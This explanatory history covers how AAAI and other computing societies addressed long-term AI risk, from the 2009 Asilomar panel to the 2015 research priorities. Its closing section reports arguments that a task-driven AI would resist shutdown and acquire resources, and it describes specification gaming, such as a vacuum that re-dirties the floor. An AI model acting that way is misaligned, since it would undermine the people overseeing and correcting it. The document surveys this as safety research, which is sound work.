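# What AAAI and other professional societies have said about long-term AI risk, 2008–2026

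## What is an official position of a professional society, and who can state one?

A professional society is a membership body for a discipline or profession. The large societies in computing run conferences, publish journals, write codes of conduct and advise governments. Since 2008, several of them, or groups of their members, have also published views on whether AI could one day cause civilisation-scale harm. Governing boards voted on some of these documents, while others give the opinion of a panel, a few former officers or a single author in a magazine. Press reports tend to treat them alike, although the difference matters for knowing what a society has committed itself to.

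### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence far exceeds people at most of those tasks. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good. When AAAI's president commissioned a study of long-term AI futures in 2008, AAAI named two sources of the concern it would examine: Good's writings and those of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge on a coming "singularity".

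Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction, whether through loss of control, deliberate misuse by people, or some other route. A researcher can expect AGI within decades and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely, or dismiss both and worry about misuse, so a society that takes a view on one of these questions has not taken a view on the rest.

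### Four societies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI research. It dates its founding to 1979, when it was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated goals include promoting AI research and the responsible use of AI, and advising those who plan and fund research. It runs an annual conference and sends its members a quarterly magazine. It is the only one of the four devoted solely to AI, and by far the smallest, with a few thousand members, although its description of itself does not include a count.

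The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers all of computing, in research, teaching and industry. It counted 103,009 members in the 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, according to *New role* (Crick, 2026), Crick's note on his election as ACM's Secretary/Treasurer.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is larger still and covers more fields. In November, IEEE (2025) announced that it had reached 500,000 members, who work on power grids, communications and photonics as well as computing. IEEE explains that only individuals, not employers, can join, vote and hold office, which distinguishes it from a trade association. Many bodies within IEEE have their own boards, including the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA, which represents the American members. IEEE calls these bodies "organizational units" in its rulebook, and much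 of what the press attributes to IEEE comes from one of them.

BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, is the British institute for people who work in IT. BCS's *Who we are* reports over 70,000 members in 150 countries. It is a charity under a royal charter of 1984. BCS (2025) describes the charter as the foundation of its objectives and, in its membership handbook, sums up the resulting obligation as making IT good for society. This stated purpose goes beyond its members' interests, and an argument about the dangers of AI fits comfortably within it.

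### Six kinds of document, in order of authority

The table below ranks documents by how fully the society as a body endorses them, not by how expert the authors are or whether they are right.

| Kind of document | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics, or position that the governing board adopts | The board or council | A code binds the members in their conduct; a position binds the society's units and spokespeople |
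| Statement by an authorised policy committee or unit | The committee's leadership or the unit's own board, often after a central review | The committee or unit, and the wider society only as far as its rules provide |
| Report of a presidential panel | The panel itself, which the president appoints | Nobody, unless the governing board adopts the findings |
| Leaders' letter | Each signatory | The signatories |
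| Survey | The people who run it | Nobody |
| Article in a society's magazine | The editors, who accept it for publication | Its author |

IEEE has the most explicit rules for the top of this list. The January edition of its rulebook, the *IEEE Policies* (IEEE, 2017), defined a public policy position statement as a "definitive statement of IEEE's corporate position", which the Board of Directors adopts. Any director, IEEE's public policy committee or a major unit can propose one. No unit may contradict a statement the board has adopted. Testimony, letters, speeches and press releases on policy must be based on an approved statement, unless the president or the chair of the policy committee waives that requirement in exceptional circumstances.

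Under the same rules, a position statement expires on the 31 December after the third anniversary of its approval, unless the board renews it, sets another date or has placed it in a small class of "core" positions. A statement approved in early 2019 would have expired at the end of 2022, so an old IEEE position on AI may no longer be in force. The 2017 edition of the rules is old, but as of June 2026, according to IEEE's *Policy Positions*, the board still approves IEEE's statements on behalf of the whole membership, and units may issue their own as long as these are not inconsistent with IEEE's global policies. Neither text requires a vote of the half million members.

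Where no broad consensus exists, IEEE advises its board and units not to take a position unless the statement acknowledges the contrary views of a significant minority. It suggests a white paper as an alternative, which may set out risks, benefits and policy options but may not recommend any of those options. So if IEEE has no position on a disputed danger from AI, that is weak evidence about how serious its members think the danger is, because they may disagree with each other.

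Codes of ethics bind individuals more strongly than any position statement does. IEEE includes its code in its board-approved *Policies*, in the same section as its procedure for complaints about members' conduct. According to ACM's *Key Issues and Resources*, ACM drew up its code after three years of consultation with its members, which is broader consultation than most position statements get. But because a code sets out duties, it can address catastrophic risk only through what practitioners must do or avoid, and it is a poor source for a society's estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is.

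### Committees and units that issue their own statements

IEEE-USA's statements are not IEEE's, even though they go through several stages of review. A committee of volunteers with expertise in the subject drafts or reviews the text. It then goes to the vice president for government relations and a Government Relations Council, through a communications review, and to IEEE-USA's board for a vote. IEEE-USA still asks readers not to attribute the result to IEEE or to any other unit. In a closing note to one such statement, on internet platforms, IEEE-USA's AI policy committee describes it as the "considered judgment of a group of U.S. IEEE members".

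Positions of other IEEE units similarly require approval by the unit's governing body and then review by the Global Policy Caucus, a group of volunteers who oversee the process for all of IEEE, according to *About The Global Policy Caucus*. The IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks* (2024) reserves approval to the society's Board of Governors, or to its Executive Committee when time is short. A sub-unit that publishes a draft must state prominently that it is not an official position. IEEE's half million members may lobby as private citizens and mention their membership and volunteer roles, provided they make clear that they do not represent IEEE.

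ACM delegates this authority further down. According to ACM, its Technology Policy Council oversees policy work worldwide, with regional committees beneath it. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025) describes the procedure in the United States. Subcommittees write the statements, policy briefs and replies to government consultations, the full committee comments on them, and the committee's Executive Committee and ACM's management give final approval. The Executive Committee has five core volunteer members: the chair, the vice chair, the previous chair and two members-at-large. ACM's president and chief executive are also members ex officio, and the president appoints the chair and vice chair.

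Under these procedures, neither ACM's elected governing council nor its 103,009 members vote on statements. A statement from the US committee therefore has ACM's authorisation but is not the considered view of the council or the members. The committee deals with federal, state and local government in the United States, while a separate committee covers Europe. It is most accurate to attribute a statement to the committee that issued it. In an earlier version of the procedures, from 2021, ACM barred subcommittees from making representations on its behalf, and the approval step in the current version has much the same effect.

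### AAAI, where the rules are thinnest

Under AAAI's published bylaws, an elected Executive Council holds all the powers of the corporation and can delegate them. A majority vote at a meeting with a quorum counts as an act of the council. The president is the principal executive officer and supervises AAAI's affairs. The articles on the council, the officers and the committees contain no rule on who may state a public position, and no definition of one like IEEE's. An official AAAI position therefore probably needs a vote of the council, or of a committee to which the council has delegated that power.

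Five percent of AAAI's members can call a special meeting for any lawful purpose, and a majority vote there counts as an act of the members, so they could conceivably pass a resolution on AI risk on their own initiative. The bylaws bar AAAI from taking part in campaigns for public office and from making attempts to influence legislation a substantial part of its work. These are the usual terms of an American tax exemption, and they would not stop the council from adopting a view on catastrophic AI risk.

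Under AAAI's bylaws, the president may establish committees to examine issues and make recommendations to the council, with the consent of the four-member Executive Committee. This is the closest thing in the bylaws to a basis for a presidential panel, the form AAAI used in 2008–2009 and again for its 2025 report. The council can accept a recommendation, amend it or take no action on it. Until the council accepts them, the findings are those of the panel's members, even if AAAI's name is prominent on the report's cover.

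Surveys and magazine articles have even less official standing. A survey records the answers of the people who filled it in. If anyone who chooses to can answer (an opt-in survey), the percentages may not hold for the membership or the field. Accepting a magazine article does not make it the opinion of AAAI's council. The council does influence who runs the magazine, because it elects the chair of the Publications Committee, which the bylaws make responsible for AAAI's publications.

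### The presidents' letter of 2023

In 2023, nineteen past, current and incoming presidents of AAAI signed a letter on how to manage progress in AI. The signatories range from Ed Feigenbaum, president in 1980–1981, to Francesca Rossi, then president, and Stephen Smith, her successor. AAAI hosts the letter on its website, and readers could easily take it for a statement by AAAI itself.

The signatories did not present the letter as a statement by AAAI. They wrote "as researchers" who had served in leadership positions, and they urged AAAI and its members to do more on safety and ethics, which suggests that AAAI was not the author. The letter also mentions no vote of the Executive Council. It closes with a disclaimer that the views are the signatories' own and do not necessarily reflect those of "their institutions". The disclaimer is weaker evidence than the rest, because "institutions" may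 mean the employers listed beside most of the names, such as IBM, Microsoft or a university, rather than AAAI.

The signatures could not have replaced such a vote either. Under the current bylaws, the council has sixteen voting seats, four for officers and twelve for elected councillors. Three of the nineteen signatories held officer seats in 2023: Rossi as president, Smith as president-elect and Bart Selman as past president. They made up three quarters of the Executive Committee, which handles day-to-day operations, but held less than a fifth of the council's votes. The other signatories had a vote only if they were councillors at the time.

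A newspaper headline beginning "AAAI says" would have misreported the letter by attributing its opinion to the council and several thousand members, whom nobody had asked to vote on it. The letter committed AAAI to so little that a different group of past officers could have published the opposite view a week later with the same standing. Still, AAAI's members elect their presidents, usually from among the best-known researchers in the field, so agreement among nineteen of them may be better evidence of expert opinion than a board statement that a committee has softened until everyone could accept it. The headline would cause more confusion if AAAI's council later adopted its own position. Readers who remembered the headline would think the society was changing its mind or repeating itself, when it was taking a position for the first time.

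## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 conclude, and on what grounds?

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, asked a group of colleagues to study the long-term future of AI. He chaired the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures with Bart Selman of Cornell University, who later signed the 2023 presidents' letter as a past president. In August 2009 the two chairs reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They gave few reasons and described their text as an interim report.

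### How the panel worked

Horvitz told John Markoff of The New York Times that he had felt "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement or assessment", because both technology enthusiasts and people afraid of intelligent machines were getting louder (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). He also compared the enthusiasts' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will one day take the faithful up to heaven. So the study was partly a reply to people outside the field, and Horvitz voiced doubts about some of them before the panel published its report.

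The terms of reference were more open. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to respond to concerns about loss of human control, reflect on economic, legal and ethical questions, and consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that constrain autonomous systems. AAAI expected a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", a phrase that allowed for either an alarming or a reassuring answer.

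AAAI lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. The participants included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. The chairs called them leading AI researchers, while Campbell (2009), in the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, wrote that the group also included ethical and legal scholars. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had just published a book on machines that make moral decisions, wrote in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they saw nobody from the machine ethics community at the meeting, although one of the panel's three subgroups dealt with ethics. The panel also assessed the ideas of Vinge and of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* presented the singularity as good news, but neither is on the list.

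According to Campbell, the panel began its work through phone calls and teleconferences in mid-2008. It met in private in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the Californian coast. AAAI gives the dates as 21–22 February and names 19 attendees in its photograph. The New York Times put the meeting on 25 February, but that was a Wednesday and Campbell described a weekend, so AAAI's dates are probably right.

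On 15 July the panel briefed other researchers at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. Horvitz and Selman moderated the hour-long session, which had six panellists, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The interim report followed in August. It is a short summary by the two chairs, without vote counts or named dissenters, and AAAI's page on the panel mentions no Executive Council vote to adopt it.

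### The sceptical findings

The subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", chaired by David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, examined the hopes and fears about AI that lay people, novelists and futurists had expressed. In AAAI's interim report, the chairs wrote that such people tend to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the many nearer opportunities and problems. They placed Kurzweil's singularity at the utopian end and stories of robots out of control at the catastrophic end. The chairs argued that both frighten people because both involve radical change, often through people losing control over the machines they create.

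The participants then reviewed earlier writing on self-improving machines. The chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and also about a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

These are separate claims, since people might lose control of a system that never improves itself. The chairs gave no probability for any of the three and no period over which they considered them unlikely. Campbell was more specific, writing after the July briefing that most members granted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was possible in theory but doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future.

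Two further results of that briefing are missing from the interim report. The panellists all agreed that human-level AI is possible in principle, and their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. So they were not sceptical because they thought machines could never match people. They are also unlikely to have all been comfortable for the same reasons, since someone who expected human-level AI by 2029 had much more cause to think about the consequences than someone who expected it around the year 3000.

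Alongside this scepticism, the panel called for research. The chairs reported a "shared sense" that better methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would help minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing in advance what it can and cannot do. Some panellists, though apparently not all, also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of self-accelerating intelligence. They expected this work to clarify how likely each kind is and what risks it would carry.

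The subgroup also suggested that researchers tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It wanted them to promote the benefits of AI and draw attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

### Misuse, privacy and law

Most of the interim report's practical advice concerns those shorter-term problems. The subgroup on these problems recommended research on using AI to protect privacy and on helping people and machines work together, including smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty.

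The same subgroup discussed criminals and hostile governments. It imagined malware that would study a person or an organisation over a long period and then act in secret. The chairs knew of no such attack but still recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

So the panel was willing to prepare for misuse before anyone had seen a case of it, but for an intelligence explosion, which was also unprecedented, it recommended some research and a good deal of reassurance. One possible justification is that the members could see how to build the malware, whereas none of them claimed to know how to build a machine that redesigns itself. Campbell reported that most of the researchers thought they could develop a virus that learns to impersonate a smartphone's owner, and quoted Mitchell's remark that "if we could do it, they could".

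The third subgroup, on ethical and legal issues, considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. It asked who would be liable when such a system behaved in a damaging and unforeseen way. It also discussed how people might respond to machines that appear to care for them but have no feelings, and it recommended involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

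The subgroups have different titles on AAAI's page and in the interim report. On its page, AAAI adds "Guidelines" to the title of McAllester's subgroup. The title of Milind Tambe's subgroup is "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" on the page and "Shorter-Term Challenges" in the interim report. IJCAI was still using wording close to AAAI's in July, so the chairs may have changed the titles while they were writing. The new titles fit the contents better, because the interim report contains no estimate of timing and no guidelines for research, although the terms of reference covered both.

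### The comparison with 1975

In 1975, more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for making genetic sequences that do not occur in nature. Biologists had already halted some experiments because they feared biological hazards. The meeting led to guidelines under which the research could continue.

Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for its association with the biologists' 1975 meeting, though they wrote in AAAI's interim report that the main reason was that it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, because the ability to modify genes was new and developing fast, and they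 met soon after a moratorium on the research. AI had no moratorium, and Horvitz and Selman described its progress as "relatively graceful". They noted that AI scientists were open about finding the pace somewhat disappointing.

The panellists saw some trends speeding up. Companies were putting more AI applications into use, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits were making sophisticated methods available to developers outside the research community. But some panellists thought that the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as examples.

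About five years later, Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* gave two other reasons why AI differed from recombinant DNA. The DNA experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and physical containment had largely addressed it. With AI, he thought researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. If AI progress sped up, the chairs' 2009 objection that it was slow would no longer hold, but there would still be no obvious way to contain the research in a laboratory.

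Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, drew a different lesson from it, telling The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public early, before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. On that view, slow progress was a good reason to hold the discussion in 2009, because there was still time.

### What the newspapers made of it

Markoff's story appeared on 25 July 2009, before the interim report, so he had to rely on interviews and on what panellists had told other scientists that month. The story opens with a group of computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The newspaper printed "Servant now, master later?" under a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in. Campbell's article followed two days later.

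| Subject | AAAI, interim report | The New York Times | Campbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of the researchers | "Overall comfort" about radical outcomes; optimism about AI | "Impressed and alarmed" | Concerned enough to discuss the risks for a year |
| Intelligence explosion or superintelligence | Overall scepticism | Researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences | Possible in theory; most members doubted it for the foreseeable future |
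| Arrival of human-level AI | No estimate | "A long way from Hal", the computer in the film *2001* | 20 to 1,000 years |
| Limits on research | No proposal | The subject of the opening sentence | No mention |
| Loss of jobs | No mention | A legitimate concern | No mention |
| Criminal use | No known cases; research in advance | A particular focus | Malware that impersonates its victim |

The New York Times article gave a much more alarmed impression than the chairs' account, mainly through its headline, opening and photograph caption. Later in the article, Markoff reported that the researchers mostly dismissed the idea of a dominant superintelligence and the idea that the internet might become intelligent by itself. The two accounts differ most on progress in AI, which impressed the researchers in his article but seemed slow to the AI scientists in the chairs' account.

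The alarm in Markoff's article came at least partly from the participants. He wrote that Horvitz was looking for ways to steer research away from a "technological catastrophe", and that some of it might take place in a high-security laboratory. Mitchell told him he had gone into the meeting very optimistic and come out wanting to speak up, especially about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. The interim report does not mention high-security laboratories. Since the meeting was private, outsiders cannot tell whether Markoff made too much of a passing remark or the chairs left out a more serious discussion. The chairs may also have stressed reassurance because of the headlines, though neither has said so.

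Readers at the time interpreted the story differently. Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, a post on his computational complexity blog, thought it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) concluded that the panel had mostly discussed near-term matters. Two weeks later, the post's writer was impressed to find that AAAI's terms of reference were more ambitious.

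### How good were the grounds?

The chairs proposed sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort, but they did not set it out. They offer as grounds the slow pace of AI research, mentioned only in the comparison with 1975, and the observation that radical predictions came largely from futurists and novelists. Who made the predictions has little bearing on whether they were right. The observation is also incomplete, since I. J. Good, the statistician behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park.

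The only direct argument on record from 2009 came from Campbell, who said most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich, a panellist from Oregon State University, added that much AI research was not aimed at general intelligence and instead produced "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow task.

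In 2010 a reader complained online that he could find nothing the panel had published to justify its position. Judging by the text, the complaint is fair, but the chairs were writing a brief interim summary and recommended that the rationale be shared later. They also never claimed that an intelligence explosion was impossible, and they called for research that might have proved them wrong.

The state of AI in 2009 is a better defence of the panel's doubts. Markoff's example of an impressive robot was one that could open doors and find an electrical outlet. Selman recalled that researchers had developed many reasoning and planning techniques that assumed something else would supply the machine's perceptions, although robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, the driverless car he linked with fellow panellist Thrun, drove "blind" in 2005. Researchers whose machines could not reliably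 recognise objects had good reason to doubt that those machines would soon design their own successors.

That defence supports a claim about the near future, perhaps the next ten years. It is much weaker support for the "low likelihood" that the chairs wanted to communicate, because they put no time limit on it. The absence of a suitable project in 2009 is little evidence about what people might start in 2015 or 2025, and some panellists thought human-level AI could be only 20 years away. Researchers had also not been good at forecasting their own field. Selman wrote that they had not anticipated the later success of neural networks (programs that learn from large amounts of data and are loosely modelled on the brain), and that many had moved away from them.

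Two of the panel's recommendations are also in tension. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" more clearly, to help judge how likely one was, yet the subgroup was ready to tell the public that the likelihood was low. The two are compatible if every version the panel considered seemed far-fetched, but the chairs did not describe the versions or explain what was wrong with each.

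The case for comfort about loss of control is even weaker, since the chairs gave no separate argument for it. Horvitz himself warned in Campbell's article that people were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for them to understand. The panel may have thought that such a system could still be too limited to escape human control on a large scale. That was a reasonable view of the software of 2009, but it depends on software staying limited.

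McAllester disagreed with part of the conclusion, even though he chaired the subgroup that dealt with it. In July 2009 he told Fortnow that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected machines that people could easily converse with, followed by an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. Asked later by email about the comforting passage, he answered that many people had supported the wording but that he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction within a few decades. He has also called the prospect an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to a newspaper report quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, an essay that lists researchers who took the risk seriously. Readers of the interim report had no way to know that the "overall skepticism" had at least one prominent exception.

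### Critics outside the panel

Bill Hibbard, a scientist who wrote about the social effects of AI, criticized the panel's reassurance on different grounds. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he accepted that people might not have to fear losing control of machines, but he worried about what the people in control would do. He argued that intelligent machines would serve their owners and could bring mass unemployment, invasions of privacy and robot armies that keep dictators in power. Wealthy people might buy themselves larger artificial minds, which would make them wealthier, until nobody else could catch up.

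Hibbard expected machines far more intelligent than people within the lifetime of children already born. He reasoned that the human mind has a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. This argument supports the possibility of such machines, but it does not show when they will arrive. It also goes further than the panel, which had unanimously called human-level AI possible. His point about control is a stronger objection to the panel's conclusions. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges had considered hostile governments only as users of malware and similar tools, and the chairs, who were comfortable about "radical outcomes", did not address AI that works as intended for a tyrant.

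In 2012 Springer reprinted AAAI's interim report in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, with short replies by Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel. Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, which had led researchers to judge the future by the narrow systems they already had. He thought neuroscience was a likely source of new ideas, and gave the example of "deep machine learning", which uses layered networks inspired by the brain's cortex. He warned that dismissing scenarios of human-level AI could be a historic mistake.

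Arel's criticism is a little unfair, since the panel had called human-level AI possible and asked for more research. But he had found a weakness in the argument from slow progress, because a single breakthrough can speed the field up. His example, deep learning, was also a good one, since Selman would soon credit it with much of the field's acceleration.

Vinge was milder, although the panel had doubted the idea of a singularity, which he had popularized. He agreed with the chairs that AI research is only part of a much larger effort to improve computing, and that better collaboration between people and machines is important. He considered such collaboration, along with continued discussion, the most important way to secure a good outcome. He thought the singularity differed from a problem like climate change because talk of it was only partly about avoiding disaster, and most people would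 join in for happy reasons.

### The final report

The panel seems never to have published a final report. The 2012 reprint still had "interim" in its title and said that the panel had not yet issued its final report. AAAI's page about the panel, which it was still maintaining in 2026, links to the chairs' August 2009 report, the slides from the IJCAI briefing and the New York Times story, but to no later report. Microsoft Research, where Horvitz worked, lists only AAAI's interim report and a set of highlights, Horvitz and Selman's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*. If the panel had finished a longer report, at least one of these pages would probably link to it.

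The interim summary therefore became the panel's final statement, and people cited it as such. The economist Robin Hanson cited it as a reason not to be alarmed when he debated the intelligence explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who considered it a serious danger. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), an online discussion of the event, one commenter called the summary an "AAAI white paper", which suggests a more finished and official document than the chairs had written. Another suspected that the researchers' stance had more to do with funding, but offered no evidence.

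The panel had a successor of a kind outside AAAI. In the presentation *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz (2015) traced the roots of the long-running project of that name to the Asilomar study in which she had taken part.

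## How did AAAI take up safety in its conferences, magazine and roadmaps after 2009?

AAAI issued no new position on long-term risk in the years after the panel's interim report, but its officers kept working on the subject. A former president founded a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, and a sitting president gave his presidential address on making AI systems dependable enough for dangerous jobs. The society's magazine and conferences also included work by researchers who thought superintelligence could get out of control. This could mean that AAAI had changed its position in practice without a vote, or that it had accepted safety as one more research topic and left open how serious the long-term danger was.

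### Horvitz's memo of 2014

In early 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2008–2009 AAAI panel, proposed to colleagues at Stanford that the university reassess AI at regular intervals for a century. Stanford accepted in June. In his founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), Horvitz wrote that the new study grew out of that panel, which had raised more questions than one group could easily address in a single setting. He chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host.

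The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) grew out of AAAI, but AAAI does not own it. A standing committee with rotating members recruits a new study panel every five years to write a report, and AAAI's council has no part in this process.

Horvitz suggested 18 topics, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether superintelligent machines could one day threaten humanity, how that might happen, and what research would make it less likely. He did not answer these questions or withdraw the scepticism that he and Bart Selman had reported in 2009. He argued for studying them because "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or show how to make them less likely.

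Elsewhere in the memo, he sounded more as he had when he chaired the 2009 panel. He expected that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals, schools and transport would do more harm than the applications people worried about. He also asked whether premature anxiety about loss of control could slow or shut down valuable research. Under the separate topic of safety and autonomy, he called for methods to specify and verify how autonomous systems behave, and noted that these methods would also be relevant to loss of control. He recalled that the 2009 panel had reviewed work that one could regard as a formal version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules for robots in his fiction.

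### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

By January 2015, several famous people had publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Tom Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, was by then AAAI's president. He and Horvitz responded with *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) during AAAI's annual conference in Austin. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research, published the opening of the piece on its blog and identified both men by their AAAI positions.

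A post on the forum LessWrong, *(misleading title removed)*, quotes longer passages from Dietterich and Horvitz. They named three kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that follows an instruction too literally. Their example of the last was a self-driving car that, when told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, drives at 300 mph and runs over pedestrians. They added that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

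The post objected that they had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem, and voiced a suspicion that they did not really believe in superintelligence. One commenter thought the post's quotations gave a misleading impression of the article, and another pointed out that both men had just signed an open letter calling for safety research. The post now has an odd title because its writer eventually gave up on the original.

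In October, Dietterich and Horvitz published a revised version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM. They lowered the car's speed in their example to 125 mph and removed the sentence about science fiction. They also expanded their list of risks to five, adding confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot, and the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth. They now wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks "to be very small and far in the future". If study showed that the risk was significant, they wanted the field to adopt safety practices against it.

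Dietterich and Horvitz also gave a technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which the 2009 summary had not done. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For many problems, the work grows so fast that even a far better computer can handle only slightly larger cases. They thought that these limits also apply to learning and reasoning, so a machine that keeps redesigning itself would run into them. They admitted that nobody had explored the question formally, and that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. The argument also has a gap, because human researchers do not have exact solutions to the hardest problems, and a machine could surpass them without such solutions.

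Dietterich and Horvitz's other new point was that a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". An autonomous program without careful oversight could be especially dangerous if it had access to weapons, financial markets or equipment that makes biologically active molecules. The 2009 chairs had mostly treated large-scale loss of control as one of a group of radical predictions about very intelligent machines, but this version of the problem did not depend on those predictions.

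It is hard to know how much either man changed his mind between January and October. In March, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported that Dietterich considered mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks the most realistic dangers, although he welcomed Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for safety research. In his essay *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, published the same year, Dietterich objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction because he thought it wrongly suggested that AI researchers handle a substance that explodes once enough of it is in one place. In the October article, the two men still put the near-term risks first. They gave the long-term risks more attention than they had in January but did not describe them as more likely.

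### The open letter and the research priorities

AAAI's AI Magazine printed the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) under "Letters to the Editor" in its Winter 2015 issue. Nearly 7,000 people had signed it by press time. Dietterich, the second name on the list, gave his title as president of AAAI. Horvitz, Selman and two other former presidents, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell, also signed, as did Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired a recently formed AAAI committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues.

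The other signatories make the letter harder to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both considered superintelligence a grave danger, signed it, but so did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued the following year that no available data suggested superintelligence would arrive in the foreseeable future. Vernor Vinge, Itamar Arel and Bill Hibbard, who had all replied to or criticised the 2009 panel, signed too. The letter recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not mention superintelligence or extinction, so people could sign it whether they worried about software bugs or the end of the human race.

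The same issue carried a longer article under the same title by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark, a physicist who headed the Future of Life Institute. They discussed the long-term concerns explicitly and presented their agenda as a continuation of efforts such as the 2008–2009 panel.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists near-term priorities in economics, law and ethics, and computer science, and divides the computer science into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that those requirements do not lead to unwanted behaviour. An example from Russell's textbook is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet that requirement by emptying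 its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, which leaves the floor no cleaner. The other two parts are security against attackers and control, the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Russell and his co-authors did not need to predict when machines would surpass people to make their case for long-term work. They argued that few researchers could be very confident that the probability of this was negligible, because experts have a poor record with such predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. A small chance is enough to justify a modest investment, they argued, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. This is a good argument for funding research, and most of the 2009 panel could have accepted it. It does not show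 that the danger is likely, and Russell and his co-authors did not claim that it did.

They did give specific reasons why control might fail. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would leave the task unfinished, even if nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation. It also has a reason to acquire information and other resources, because these help with almost any task. The three authors therefore recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist when people try to shut them down or change their goals, and suggested trying to build them by designing their goals or decision procedures differently.

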